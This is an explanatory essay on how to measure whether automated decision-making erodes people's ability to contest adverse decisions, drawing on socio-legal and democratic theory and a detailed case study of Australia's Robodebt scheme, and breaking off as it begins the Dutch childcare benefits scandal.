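# Measuring whether AI deployment erodes citizens' practical capacity to contest institutional decisions

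## What it takes to contest a decision, and how that could be measured

Governments, insurers and online platforms use software to decide who receives a benefit, a medical treatment, a visa or a hearing. An automated decision is one that software makes wholly or largely by itself, using fixed rules that people wrote or an AI model trained on past data. An adverse decision denies, reduces or reclaims something, or imposes a penalty. A person who thinks an adverse decision is wrong can complain, appeal, sue, sign a petition or join a protest. These are all forms of contestation, which means trying to change the decision or the rule behind it.

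The law often lets people contest decisions, and European law includes a right to contest certain automated ones. People's practical capacity to contest, meaning what they can actually do to get a wrong decision changed, is harder to observe. Someone with a right of appeal may miss the deadline, win but never receive the money, or never find out that software made a decision about them. Testing whether automation is shrinking this capacity requires first deciding what to count.

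### Gradual disempowerment and a critique of it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on existential risk, presents the broadest version of the worry. It argues that humanity could lose its influence over its future without any sudden takeover by machines. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people deliberately steer them, for instance by voting, and partly because they cannot run without human workers. A state needs taxpayers, police, soldiers and officials, and an official or a soldier can question an order or use discretion in a hard case. If AI does the work, the state has less reason to heed its citizens. The paper compares this to the historical example of rentier states, which live on revenue such as oil income and so depend less on the people they govern.

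Kulveit and colleagues write that democratic processes "might persist formally but become less meaningful". Consultations, oversight boards and protests would continue but have less and less effect, as AI-run administration became too complex for citizens to criticise and the state got better at anticipating resistance. A list of the country's institutions would not reveal the problem, and the country might even look well run, with less crime and quicker services. The paper therefore calls for metrics, including one for how effectively traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. It does not say how to compute that metric, and it concedes that many social systems have no external reference point to measure against.

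Decisions about individuals are a sensible place to begin because they can be checked against the law. A judge can review a file and say whether the person should have received a payment, but nobody can assess a culture that way. This focus is narrow, since evidence that an appeals system works well would show little about whether voters still control legislation.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, rejects the idea that society will slide into disempowerment without meaningful opposition. On Jedlička's reading, every feedback loop in the gradual scenarios reinforces the risk, and people only watch. But people have resisted new technology before. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded protective rules on AI in 2023. Institutions also differ between the European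 Union, the United States and China, so Jedlička expects paths that branch or reverse, whereas Kulveit and colleagues foresee global and permanent disempowerment.

The critique is stronger against the forecast's claim of inevitability than against its proposed mechanism. Both papers allow that an appeals process could survive as an empty form, but they disagree about what would follow. The forecast predicts that challenges will fail and the rule will stay as it is, while the critique predicts that an empty process will provoke opposition outside it that eventually forces a change. The volume of protest can't show which is right. In Jedlička's own examples, the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. The relevant evidence would be rule correction, a change to the rule or system that follows from successful challenges,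 and the time it took. Collective contestatory power is the ability of affected people to bring about such a change, acting together or through representatives.

### Naming, blaming, claiming, and the power to contest

Sociologists of law have long observed that most grievances never reach an institution. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) divides the path from injury to dispute into three transformations. In naming, a person comes to see an experience as harmful. In blaming, they hold somebody responsible and believe that something might be done about it. In claiming, they take the grievance to the responsible party and ask for a remedy. The claim becomes a dispute once that party rejects it, wholly or in part, or delays in a way the claimant sees as resistance. In the paper's example, shipyard workers who had installed insulation for ten years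 took breathing trouble for granted, and asbestosis became a basis for compensation only when they stopped doing so.

According to Felstiner and colleagues, most attrition happens early, and naming may matter more than any later choice. They therefore warn against counting cases, since the count leaves out everyone who dropped out before an institution opened a file, and institutions can manipulate it. They also suspected that late-stage reforms, such as fee waivers and small claims courts, mainly help people who have already recognised their injury. We should suspect the same of any tool that makes filing cheaper. Hammerslev's *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, a synthesis of 572 articles that apply or cite the framework, finds that many sorting mechanisms operate before a problem becomes a legal case. It describes this phase as iterative, whereas the original framework was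 linear. The three transformations are best treated as points where people drop out, in whatever order they reach them.

It is hard to count people who do not know that anything happened to them. Felstiner and colleagues point out that asking people about symptoms may change what they perceive. Researchers can sometimes avoid asking, for example by reading loan documents to find house buyers who signed unfair contracts. This approach suits automated decisions fairly well. If a system stores the data it used about a person and the decision it made, auditors can search for wrong decisions without first asking anyone whether they feel wronged.

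Political philosophy offers a reason why lost challenges should matter to a democracy, beyond the money involved. Philip Pettit's *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004) compares citizens to newspaper editors. Citizens collectively author the law through elections, and electoral competition guards against governments overlooking good policies. They edit the law through courts, tribunals and ombudsmen (independent officials who investigate complaints), striking out measures that serve only a faction or a circle of insiders. An editor has three kinds of control over a writer. Interventional control means rejecting or amending the piece. Inhibitory control works because the writer anticipates the editor's reaction. Virtual control is the editor's share of responsibility for a piece published unchanged, because the editor could have stopped it.

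On this account, the power to contest matters even when nobody uses it. *The what, the why and the how of democracy* (Pettit, 2025) makes the same point by distinguishing active protest, through the media, the courts or the streets, from a standby form in which citizens are merely ready to object. Either form can also work through proxies such as campaign groups and inspectorates. For Pettit, the whole arrangement works if people disappointed by a measure have reason to call it tough luck and no reason to see it as the work of a hostile or indifferent will. An earlier draft, *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (Pettit, 2002), names preconditions for contesting by argument. Citizens need a common stock of reasons that everyone accepts as relevant, they must be able to see what government does and how it justifies its actions, and they must trust the bodies that hear challenges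 to be impartial.

Under Pettit's theory, a small number of appeals could have two explanations. Officials may be deciding carefully because they fear the tribunal, in which case inhibitory control is working and there is little to appeal. Or people may have lost the means to appeal. Appeal statistics look the same in both cases, but the number of wrong decisions should differ. It should fall along with appeals if officials are being careful, and hold steady or rise if people can no longer object.

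### The steps of a challenge

A person affected by an adverse decision has to get through several steps before anything changes. They must learn that the decision exists, which they may not if software lowers a payment without telling them. They must see that it may be wrong and file a challenge in time. The challenge must reach an independent reviewer, which often means going through internal review by the body that made the decision before reaching external review by a tribunal, court or ombudsman. The reviewer must examine the case fairly, without assuming that the computer is right. If the challenge succeeds, the person must get a remedy, such as repayment. If the rule itself was at fault, someone must also change it, or everyone else subject to it will remain wronged.

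Losses compound along this path. If 80% of the remaining wronged people pass each of the six steps up to the remedy, only about 26% of the original group obtain one. A system can therefore correct few of its errors even when no single step looks especially bad.

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, sorts contestation failures into five types, and most of them fit somewhere on this path.

| Step | What failure looks like | Stewart's type |
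|---|---|---|
| Learning of the decision | The person never hears of it | None |
| Seeing that it may be wrong | No reason, or a reason the person cannot check | Opacity; explanation without evidence |
| Filing in time | Short deadline, cost, exhaustion | None |
| Reaching an independent reviewer | No appeal body exists | Evidence without forum |
| A fair review | Reviewers follow no clear criteria, or the person cannot prove the error | Forum without standards; explanation without evidence |
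| A remedy | The body admits the error and leaves the record as it was | Standards without remedies |
| A changed rule | The same error recurs for others | None, though changes to the system appear among the remedies |

The taxonomy improves on the list of steps in one way, by separating explanation from evidence. An applicant who is told that their risk score was 0.73 has an explanation, but they cannot verify the score, compare it with the scores of similar applicants, or test whether correcting an entry would change it. Stewart argues that transparency rules mostly address opacity and so do not provide everything a challenger needs. The taxonomy has gaps at three steps. At two of them, people drop out without leaving a record, because they never hear of the decision or never file. The third is the last step, where the benefit goes to people who did not bring the case.

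Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, in fields from hiring and credit to criminal justice and welfare. Of the 120 resolved cases, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had obtained at least some evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 where they had none. Explanations seemed to make no difference. Among challengers with evidence, the success rate was 94% both for those given a detailed explanation and for those given none. The four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no evidence all lost. Six claims against online platforms failed despite full scrutiny of the algorithm, because a US statute known as Section 230 shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

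These figures are weaker than they look. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and a strong case may win both the disclosure of evidence and the judgment, so Stewart claims no causal effect. Eleven cases is a small group, and one researcher did all the coding. The paper's counts of the failures outside the platform cases also differ from passage to passage. The coding is somewhat circular, because plaintiffs who could state specific, testable claims about a system counted as having partial access to evidence, and such plaintiffs were more likely to win anyway. The overall success rate of 85% covers only disputes that had survived every earlier filter, so it does not show how many wronged people never sued.

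Two of the cases show, as a success rate cannot, that some errors are visible only across many files, which no single appellant has. The US agency that enforces employment discrimination law obtained a $365,000 settlement from the company iTutorGroup in 2023 because results pooled across many applicants revealed that its hiring software was screening out older people. Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court had sentenced with the help of a risk score called COMPAS, could neither check his own score nor compare it with other defendants' scores, and he lost his challenge in 2016. The only challenge in Stewart's sample that succeeded without evidence was also collective. California's unemployment agency reversed mass lockouts of claimants in 2021 after public outcry and pressure from legislators.

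### Appeal rate, overturn rate, correction rate

Agencies that publish data on challenges usually report how many people appealed and how many won. Three rates need defining, and official statistics rarely include the third.

Appeal rate = adverse decisions that people formally challenge ÷ all adverse decisions

Overturn rate = challenges that end with the decision wholly or partly changed ÷ all decided challenges

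Correction rate = wrong adverse decisions that someone puts right ÷ all wrong adverse decisions, challenged or not

An invented example shows how far they can diverge. An agency makes 100,000 adverse decisions a year, and 10,000 of them are wrong. Five percent of the people it wrongs appeal, as do 1% of the 90,000 it treats correctly, since people can be mistaken about their own case. Then the agency automates. It still makes 100,000 adverse decisions a year, but now 20,000 are wrong, and only 2% of the people it wrongs appeal, perhaps because the new letters are harder to understand. Assume that reviewers decide every appeal correctly, overturning the wrong decisions and upholding the correct ones.

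| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Appeals by wronged people | 500 | 400 |
| Appeals by others | 900 | 800 |
| All appeals | 1,400 | 1,200 |
| Appeal rate | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Overturn rate | 36% | 33% |
| Correction rate | 5% | 2% |
| Errors left uncorrected | 9,500 | 19,600 |

The two published rates barely change. A minister could read them as a mild improvement, with slightly fewer complaints and slightly fewer of them justified. Meanwhile the number of uncorrected errors has more than doubled. The overturn rate doesn't show this because it depends on the mix of people who appeal. There are twice as many wronged people, but each is less than half as likely to appeal, so the two changes nearly cancel out. The overturn rate can even rise when wronged people become less likely to appeal. If automation also discouraged people with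 no case, cutting their appeal rate from 1% to 0.5%, the overturn rate would rise to 50% with the correction rate still at 2%.

Real reviewers make mistakes, and assuming otherwise is the most generous part of the example. Suppose instead that after automation they begin to defer to the software and overturn only half of the wrong decisions they see. The correction rate then drops to 1% and the overturn rate to 17%. A reader who had only the overturn rate could not tell this deference from a real gain in accuracy.

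A simple identity ties the rates together, provided that every appeal reaches a decision and reviewers never overturn a correct one:

Correction rate = appeal rate × overturn rate ÷ error rate

The error rate is the share of adverse decisions that are wrong, and appeal records do not contain it. To measure it, someone independent of the agency has to review a random sample of adverse decisions afresh, including those that nobody appealed. The sample need not be large. In the invented agency, 400 files from each year would be enough to tell the two years apart, because reviewers would find about 40 wrong decisions before automation and about 80 after it, with a margin of error of three or four percentage points either way.

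Appeal records alone permit a weaker check, which *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) develops for platforms that remove users' posts. If a platform claims that 99% of its removals are correct, then one million removals should include about 10,000 wrongful ones. If appeals reverse many more than that, this is evidence against the claim. At 98%, the expected number is 20,000. The paper says the check remains valid when few people appeal, but is less likely to expose an overstated figure. For example, the invented agency could claim after automation that 99.6% of its adverse decisions were correct, and its 400 successful appeals would not contradict the claim, even though the true figure is 80%.

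Mistakes by the second reviewers are a more serious threat to the check, so the paper recommends having new reviewers decide a sample of granted appeals again without knowing the earlier outcome. Even this fails if the software, the reviewers and the auditors all apply the same mistaken reading of the policy, because no record would then show the errors.

In terms of these rates, erosion is a sustained fall in the correction rate, or in rule correction, that can be attributed to automation. Attribution is difficult because other changes, such as a cut to legal aid in the year the software was introduced, could produce the same fall. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs a similar programme that did not automate, or some other way to separate the causes.

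### Whether accurate decisions need contesting

One objection is that if software becomes accurate enough, people can do without the safeguard of being able to contest its decisions. Suppose that automation had reduced the wrong decisions from 10,000 to 2,000, with 2% of the wronged appealing, as in the original example. The correction rate would still have fallen from 5% to 2%, but only 1,960 errors would remain, compared with 9,500 under the old system. Most people would prefer the new system.

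The gain in this scenario is real, and a falling correction rate does not prove that people are worse off overall, so it has to be read alongside the number of errors. But accuracy always means agreement with some standard, and that standard may itself be in dispute. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) separates three layers of a decision, using the example of a school that looks for cheating. The first is the fact the school cares about, which is whether the student cheated. The second is the decision that the student's true data would warrant, given how much risk of a false accusation the school accepts. The third is the decision the school actually reaches, with an imperfect model and possibly faulty data. A student can contest the result by showing that equally good models disagree about them, that the school holds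 wrong information, or that it overlooked a fact that settles the matter.

Even if all of these objections fail, a decision can still be contested. Freiesleben and colleagues note that the student may dispute the principle, such as whether using AI in an exam deserves punishment at all, or the threshold for an accusation. If a school accuses everyone whose probability of having cheated exceeds 80%, up to a fifth of the accused may be innocent even if its probabilities are perfect. Better estimates from the same data would not help them, because the school accepted that risk when it chose the threshold.

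Software can apply its rules perfectly and still make wrong decisions, most plainly when a rule is unlawful. Suppose a statute entitles all carers to a payment, but an agency programs its rule-based software to refuse carers who work part-time. Auditors who compare the software's output with the agency's manual will report perfect accuracy, although every part-time carer has lost money the law promised them. A real example of an unlawful rule is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients. In the correction rate, "wrong" must therefore mean wrong in law, regardless of the software's specification. This definition still excludes rules that are lawful but unjust, and people who object to those must seek rule correction through politics.

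*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes between showing that a model is reliable over its whole track record, which developers and authorities must do, and contesting one past decision, which requires the person affected to find the error. Accuracy figures therefore often fail to address a complaint. Someone who knows that a model is 98% accurate still cannot tell whether their own case is among the 2% it got wrong.

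Under the legal definition of a wrong decision, a court ruling can sharply raise the error rate for past years. When a court strikes down a rule, decisions that everyone had counted as correct may turn out to have been wrong all along, including those that nobody appealed. The correction rate for those years then depends on whether the agency reopens the old files or pays only the people who sued.

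## Australia's Robodebt: unlawful debts that few people appealed

In November 2019 the Federal Court of Australia ruled that one person's welfare debt was unlawful, on grounds that applied to hundreds of thousands of others. These debts came from Robodebt, a programme that the government piloted in 2015, rolled out in September 2016 and closed in June 2020. It raised 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people, according to *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026). Terry Carney, a law professor and one of the scheme's main analysts, also sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT), the independent body that reviewed federal decisions at the time. In 2017 he was one of the first people to rule on the scheme, holding in five cases that the method behind the debts was unlawful.

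### How averaging produced a debt

Australian unemployment and student payments depend on what the recipient earned in each fortnight. People with part-time or casual work had to report those earnings, and Robodebt compared their reports with the yearly totals that employers had given the tax office. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), by the judge who led the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT) after the scandal, describes the steps. Software spread the yearly figure evenly over the fortnights in a set period, usually the employment dates the employer had given. If the result suggested that someone had earned more than they had reported, the department asked them to explain. If they did not reply, or if the department found their explanation unsatisfactory, it assumed that it had overpaid them and that this was their fault. It then raised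 a debt and added a 10% "recovery fee".

A simplified example shows how this could create a false debt. Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman works for the first half of the tax year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, truthfully reports no income and receives the full benefit for the other half. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her $13,000 and gives the whole year as the period of employment.

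| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight, first 13 fortnights | $1,000 | $500 |
| Earnings per fortnight, last 13 fortnights | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due per fortnight, last 13 fortnights | $500 | $300 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight, last 13 fortnights | $500 | $500 |
| Total overpayment | $0 | $2,600 |

With the fee, the department would demand $2,860 from someone who owed nothing. Correct employment dates would have prevented her debt but would not have helped a casual worker who claimed only in fortnights without shifts. Carney says in the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023) that averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings, who were just 7% of recipients in the department's own data. An Austaxpolicy article points out that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

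Robodebt was fixed-rule software with no trained model, and it made no predictions. Carney thinks even "automated decision-making" is a stretch, since the scheme mostly removed the human investigators from an existing data-matching process. Before Robodebt, compliance officers examined about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment, and often asked the employer for details. Robodebt targeted the remaining files. It began with 866,857 discrepancies from three tax years, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a campaign group's selection from the report of the public inquiry into the scheme. Carney says the system generated 20,000 debts a week, but that can only have been a peak, because forty weeks at that rate would have produced every debt the scheme ever raised.

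The department had good evidence about the error rate before Robodebt started. In 2014 its staff compared debts calculated by averaging with debts calculated by hand, and just over 95% of them differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*. This was close to the independent check that a correction rate requires, although "differed" covers small discrepancies as well as large ones. That December, in-house lawyers advised that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. Averaging was lawful in some cases, and officers had occasionally used it before, usually when the recipient agreed that the result matched their real income. Robodebt treated the average as sufficient proof on its own, and the government went ahead without changing the law.

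### From the letter to the tribunal

The woman in the example would have received a request to go online and explain a discrepancy. The request would have given her an income figure and a period of employment, either of which might be wrong, but the department kept secret how its method worked. To disprove the figure, she would have needed payslips or other evidence of her earnings for each fortnight, for periods up to five years earlier. When she originally reported her income, nobody had told her that she might need to keep this evidence. In early 2017, a whistleblower at the agency said that staff were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence people had already supplied.

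People who did not respond to the letters were given a debt, and about 70,000 did not respond, according to slides by Carney (2020). Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that some could not respond because of disadvantage, disability or distress. The department was supposed to exclude some vulnerable people or give them extra help, but the markers on their files often lapsed. Current recipients who had not agreed a repayment plan within 28 days lost part of their benefit, and the department could take former recipients' tax refunds or send debt collectors.

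Anyone who wanted to dispute the debt had to go through two rounds of internal review. The original decision-maker first reconsidered the case, and then an authorised review officer looked at it. The department required both steps, although the law required only the second. Carney adds that the AAT could review only a final decision, and that the department made a practice of delaying or refusing to issue one, which left people arguing with the agency or giving up. The AAT's procedure was free and fairly informal. The person appealing was usually the only party at a private hearing, and the tribunal did not publish the result.

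There is no count of how many people asked for an internal review of their Robodebt debts, how many won, or how many lost and went no further. The department had not tagged Robodebt cases in its files, so identifying those that reached the AAT meant searching debt records by hand for suspicious runs of identical fortnightly earnings. Carney reports that doing the same for internal reviews was not feasible.

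### How many debts reached the tribunal

The Royal Commission into the scheme, which reported in July 2023, counted 424 tribunal cases that rejected income averaging, a figure the responsible minister gave in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Kyrou and The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* also draw on the Commission's report, but give 431. The Commission published a corrected edition four days after the first, which may explain the difference. The tribunal accepted averaging in about 114 other cases, but the Commission found that those rulings had not considered the relevant law.

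In some cases the tribunal found only that averaging did not prove the particular debt under review. Carney counts about 210 first-tier rulings that went further and held Robodebt itself unlawful.

Carney also calculates that one wrong decision in 2,000, or 0.05%, reached external review, using the 794,000 debts raised as the denominator. The department began many more reviews than that. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists 220,439 before 2017, 681,292 under a second version of the programme from early 2017, and 247,459 under a third from October 2018, which adds up to 1,149,190. The rate depends on the choice of denominator and on which rulings are counted.

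| Denominator | Number | Rulings that rejected averaging (424 or 431) | All rulings on averaging (538 or 545) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews begun | 1,149,190 | 0.04% | 0.05% |
| Debts raised | 794,000 | 0.05% | 0.07% |
| People with a debt | 526,000 | 0.08% | 0.10% |

The appeal rate should be calculated per debt, because a review that ended without a debt left nothing to appeal. One in 2,000 of the debts is about 400 cases, close to the number of rulings that rejected averaging. The rate should also count the cases in which the tribunal accepted averaging, which brings the external appeal rate to about 0.07%. That figure still omits people who withdrew or settled before a ruling, and it includes rulings as late as 2022, after the scheme had closed.

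About 79% of these rulings rejected averaging, so the appeals system mostly worked for the people who reached it. But a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful whether or not anyone appealed, so the tribunal corrected only about 0.05% of the unlawful debts. Some of the other people may have been overpaid, but the department had no proof of it. Internal reviewers may have corrected more debts, but nobody can now establish how many.

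The 2014 comparison rules out careful decision-making as the reason so few people appealed. It is harder to tell whether automation lowered the appeal rate, because there is no equivalent figure for the debts that officers used to calculate by hand.

### Why winning changed nothing

Carney made his first Robodebt ruling on 8 March 2017. Before ruling, he used the tribunal's powers to require the department to answer specific questions of law. He also invited it to the hearing, but it did not attend. In its written submissions, the department left two of the questions unanswered and did not consider whether averaging was lawful. Carney set the debt aside, holding that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment. The department's lawyers found no grounds to challenge the ruling, but the department kept averaging.

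The department could carry on because an AAT decision settled only the case in hand. Another member of the tribunal could decide the next one differently, and the department justified continuing by pointing out that not every member had rejected averaging. The department did not tell the tribunal about Carney's ruling in later cases, although according to Kyrou it was obliged to, because Australian government bodies must act as "model litigants". Later appellants could not cite the ruling because first-tier decisions were unpublished, so each had to start again, while the department knew about every earlier case.

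The department never appealed to the tribunal's second tier against any of the rulings that rejected averaging. Such an appeal would normally have led to a published decision. Kyrou quotes an internal recommendation from May 2018 that advised against a challenge because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. The Royal Commission found that not appealing had shielded the department from bad publicity. Carney calls the failure to appeal a deliberate way to stop a ruling from applying generally.

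Officials anticipated a reviewer's reaction, as in Pettit's inhibitory control, but they responded by keeping the question away from any forum whose answer would become public rather than by deciding more carefully. This also differs from courts deferring to an agency, since most of these tribunal rulings went against the department.

The rulings also did not reach the people inside the department who could have acted on them. Kyrou reports that the department's most senior official did not learn of them, although the law required that official to take relevant tribunal decisions into account. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews, admitted to the Commission that she had never read a significant 2017 ruling against the debts, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). Internal reviews might have applied the tribunal's reasoning to thousands of people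 who never reached the tribunal, but only if the person running them knew what it had decided.

Other ways of challenging the scheme also failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an inquiry in early 2017, but the Commission found that the departments running the scheme deceived the Ombudsman's office, in part by withholding the 2014 legal advice. In 2018 an article by Carney and another tribunal ruling prompted officials to seek advice from outside solicitors. In draft advice delivered that August, the solicitors agreed that averaging was impermissible. Officials did not have the advice finalised or act on it.

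As Jedlička would predict, the empty official process provoked plenty of opposition outside it. The Commission described the criticism in early 2017 as "deafening", and an online campaign called #NotMyDebt collected people's stories. This opposition may not have forced the change, since ministers withstood the campaign for more than two years and changed the rule only when a court was about to decide.

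### Thirty-two months to change the rule

The department stopped relying solely on averaging in November 2019, according to a summary by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. That correction came two years and eight months after Carney's ruling of 8 March 2017, but measuring from other starting points gives quite different results.

| Starting point | Date | Time until November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
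| In-house lawyers advise that averaging conflicts with the law | December 2014 | 4 years 11 months |
| Carney's first ruling that it is unlawful | 8 March 2017 | 2 years 8 months |
| Outside solicitors' draft advice agrees | August 2018 | 1 year 3 months |
| First test case starts in the Federal Court | February 2019 | 9 months |

Carney's ruling is the best starting point for a measure of contestation because it was the first time a challenger won on a ground that applied to everyone. Other tribunal members had begun to question averaging in 2016, so thirty-two months may slightly understate the delay. The first line of the table measures how long officials ignored their own lawyers, which is a different failing. The last line shows how quickly the rule changed once someone challenged it in court.

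By the figures in the government's response, 928,751 of the 1,149,190 reviews, or 81%, belonged to versions of the programme that started after the beginning of 2017. If the department had promptly accepted or appealed Carney's ruling, most of the people reviewed under those versions might never have received a letter. Carney cites a 1977 case in which the government had refused unemployment payments to claimants over the summer school break. The High Court ruled on that policy within months, before Australia had most of the review mechanisms that failed in Robodebt. One case does not establish a norm, but it shows that legal change need not take the thirty-two months it took in Robodebt.

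The Federal Court nearly did not get to rule on Robodebt. According to Carney, the government cancelled the debt in the first test case in May 2019, as it was coming on for hearing, leaving the judge nothing to decide. It also cancelled the debt in the second case, *Amato v Commonwealth*, which survived only because the government refused to pay interest on money it had already taken. An overturn rate counts a cancelled debt as a success, but cancellation can stop the underlying rule from being corrected, because the challenger gets the money back without a ruling that could help everyone else.

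On 27 November 2019 the court declared the *Amato* debt unlawful. Its decision was public, and the department could no longer claim that reviewers disagreed. The ruling did not return anyone else's money. A class action that began the same year did more for the other people with debts, because it covered them whether or not they had appealed. The government settled it in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. Altogether the government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people, and the debts it repaid or cancelled came to $1.751 billion.

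The correction rate in this case therefore depends heavily on when it is measured. By October 2019 external review had corrected roughly one debt in 2,000, but a year or two later the government had reversed most of the debts. In 2020 Carney doubted whether the repayments would reach people who had never answered the letters, or whose bank details were missing or out of date. Compensation took longer than the reversals. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second settlement that added $475 million, after claimants argued the original sum had been inadequate.

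The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), which examined six people referred by the Royal Commission, finished in the same year. It found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the former prime minister Scott Morrison, according to a statement by Andrew Wilkie (2026), a member of parliament. Wilkie regretted the lack of criminal referrals.

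Automation explains only part of this. An official with a calculator could have applied the same unlawful rule, people chose to hide legal advice and avoid appeals, and first-tier rulings would have been unpublished in any case. The software made it cheap to pursue hundreds of thousands of people, including those whom officers would have considered unlikely to owe anything. It also removed the officer who used to contact the employer, which left the recipient to find errors. It is therefore reasonable to blame automation for many of the errors and much of the burden of disproving them, but the people in charge were mostly responsible for the failure to correct the rule.

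### The reforms and their status in 2026

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended changes to almost every stage of this path, including publishing important tribunal rulings and introducing a consistent legal framework for automation. The government replaced the AAT with the Administrative Review Tribunal (ART) in October 2024. The ART's president must now inform ministers, agencies and the Administrative Review Council, an expert body, of systemic issues that appear in the tribunal's cases. The government had stopped funding the council in 2015–16, just as Robodebt was starting.

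The tribunal can also make an agency attend a hearing, and it must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law. The president can send an important case to a new Guidance and Appeals Panel, whose rulings other members must normally take into account in similar cases. Kyrou believes that with these powers the tribunal would have dealt with Robodebt by March 2017. He concedes that the department could have avoided a panel ruling by offering to settle, much as the government tried to do in the Federal Court.

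A different problem with benefit debts provided an early test. In August 2024, in *FTXB*, the AAT cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services assigned earnings to particular benefit fortnights. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) records that in October the department announced it would review the affected debts under its own interpretation of the law rather than the tribunal's. In December Kyrou, as president of the new tribunal, referred the matter to the council as its first systemic issue. In March 2025 the council declined to hold an inquiry.

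Carney is fairly positive about this episode because the tribunal raised the issue quickly and officials suspended debt recovery reasonably soon. A department may also be right to disagree with a tribunal, and this one disagreed openly, whereas it had kept quiet during Robodebt. But a referral requires very little of the agency, which has three months to report what it has done. Nothing guarantees that it will meet the deadline or fix the problem.

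The duty also doesn't cover errors that never come before the tribunal. From April 2022 an automated system cancelled jobseekers' payments and imposed other penalties in ways that did not match the legislation. Carney notes that the ART neither detected this nor referred it. The responsible department eventually noticed the mismatch and paused the cancellations. If the next faulty scheme has an external appeal rate near 0.07%, the tribunal may again see only a few hundred cases among hundreds of thousands, though this time it would have to look for a pattern.

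Publication has improved only modestly. The ART had published 104 social security decisions by the end of July 2025, and had finalised 4,358 such cases by the end of June. Most cases raise no new legal question, so publishing about 2% of them is not in itself a failure. But second-tier hearings in social security cases, which were public under the old system, no longer are. Public knowledge of an important ruling now depends on the tribunal recognising its importance.

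The Ombudsman's report examined what four agencies do with the tribunal rulings they receive. These agencies account for most of the tribunal's caseload and include Services Australia, which now runs welfare payments. None had a public strategy for learning from tribunal decisions. The report recommended that agencies publish a commitment to do so, train staff in the new referral powers, and report to senior executives every quarter on trends in rulings, overturn rates, settlements and withdrawals. Settlements and withdrawals matter because a run of cancelled debts can be a sign that an agency is avoiding a ruling. A separate Act of 2025 requires agency heads and their staff to assist the Ombudsman's investigations.

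Progress on a law about automated decisions has been slower. In November 2023 the government promised a comprehensive legal framework, and a year later it consulted on one. In March 2026 Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, was still calling for such a law in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026). The definition of a reviewable "decision", which had allowed the department to keep people away from the tribunal, had still not been reformed when Carney wrote later that year. The government also refused to end the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents, so the method of a future scheme could be hidden in them.

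In 2023 Carney said the reforms would guarantee there could be no second Robodebt. By 2026 he judged that they had restored adequate remedies for individuals but did too little about harm to whole groups. He asks what would happen to a scheme with all of Robodebt's faults except its illegality. The courts stopped Robodebt on a point of law, and they might have no grounds to strike down a lawful scheme built on bad arithmetic.

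From 10 December 2026, an amendment to the Privacy Act requires organisations to state in their privacy policies when a computer program uses personal information to make, or substantially help to make, decisions that significantly affect people. Carney reads this as requiring them to disclose that they use such a program, but not how it works. The woman in the example might then learn that software had assessed her income, but not that it had spread six months' wages over twelve months.

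## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: courts that sided with the tax authority

Most Robodebt debtors who got a ruling from the Australian tribunal won. Dutch parents who challenged demands to repay childcare benefit could appeal to the country's highest administrative court, which publishes its rulings and can bind the tax authority. For eight years they lost there on the most important issue, which was whether the tax authority could cut their benefit to zero because they could not prove they had paid all of their childcare costs. The court reversed its position on 23 October 2019, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

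The court is a division of the Council of State (Raad van State), which also advises on legislation. In a review of its own conduct, *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (Raad van State, 2021), the court concludes that it could and should have changed course earlier, and apologises to the parents.

### Paid in advance, reclaimed in full

Since 2005 the Dutch state has paid working parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare. It covers a share that depends on income, and parents must pay the rest, known as their own contribution. In 2019 the average recipient claimed for €6,500 of childcare and received €4,700. The tax authority's benefits department pays in advance, before it can check the claim, and sets the final amount after the year ends.

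At first the department mostly paid claims without checking them. It began systematic checks only after 2009, so repayment demands for 2005 to 2009 kept arriving until 2014. A family could face several at once, adding up to tens of thousands of euros. Before 2012 the money went to the parents, who had to pass it on to the childminder or nursery, and many kept no records. Some had given their government login to dishonest agencies that claimed in their name.

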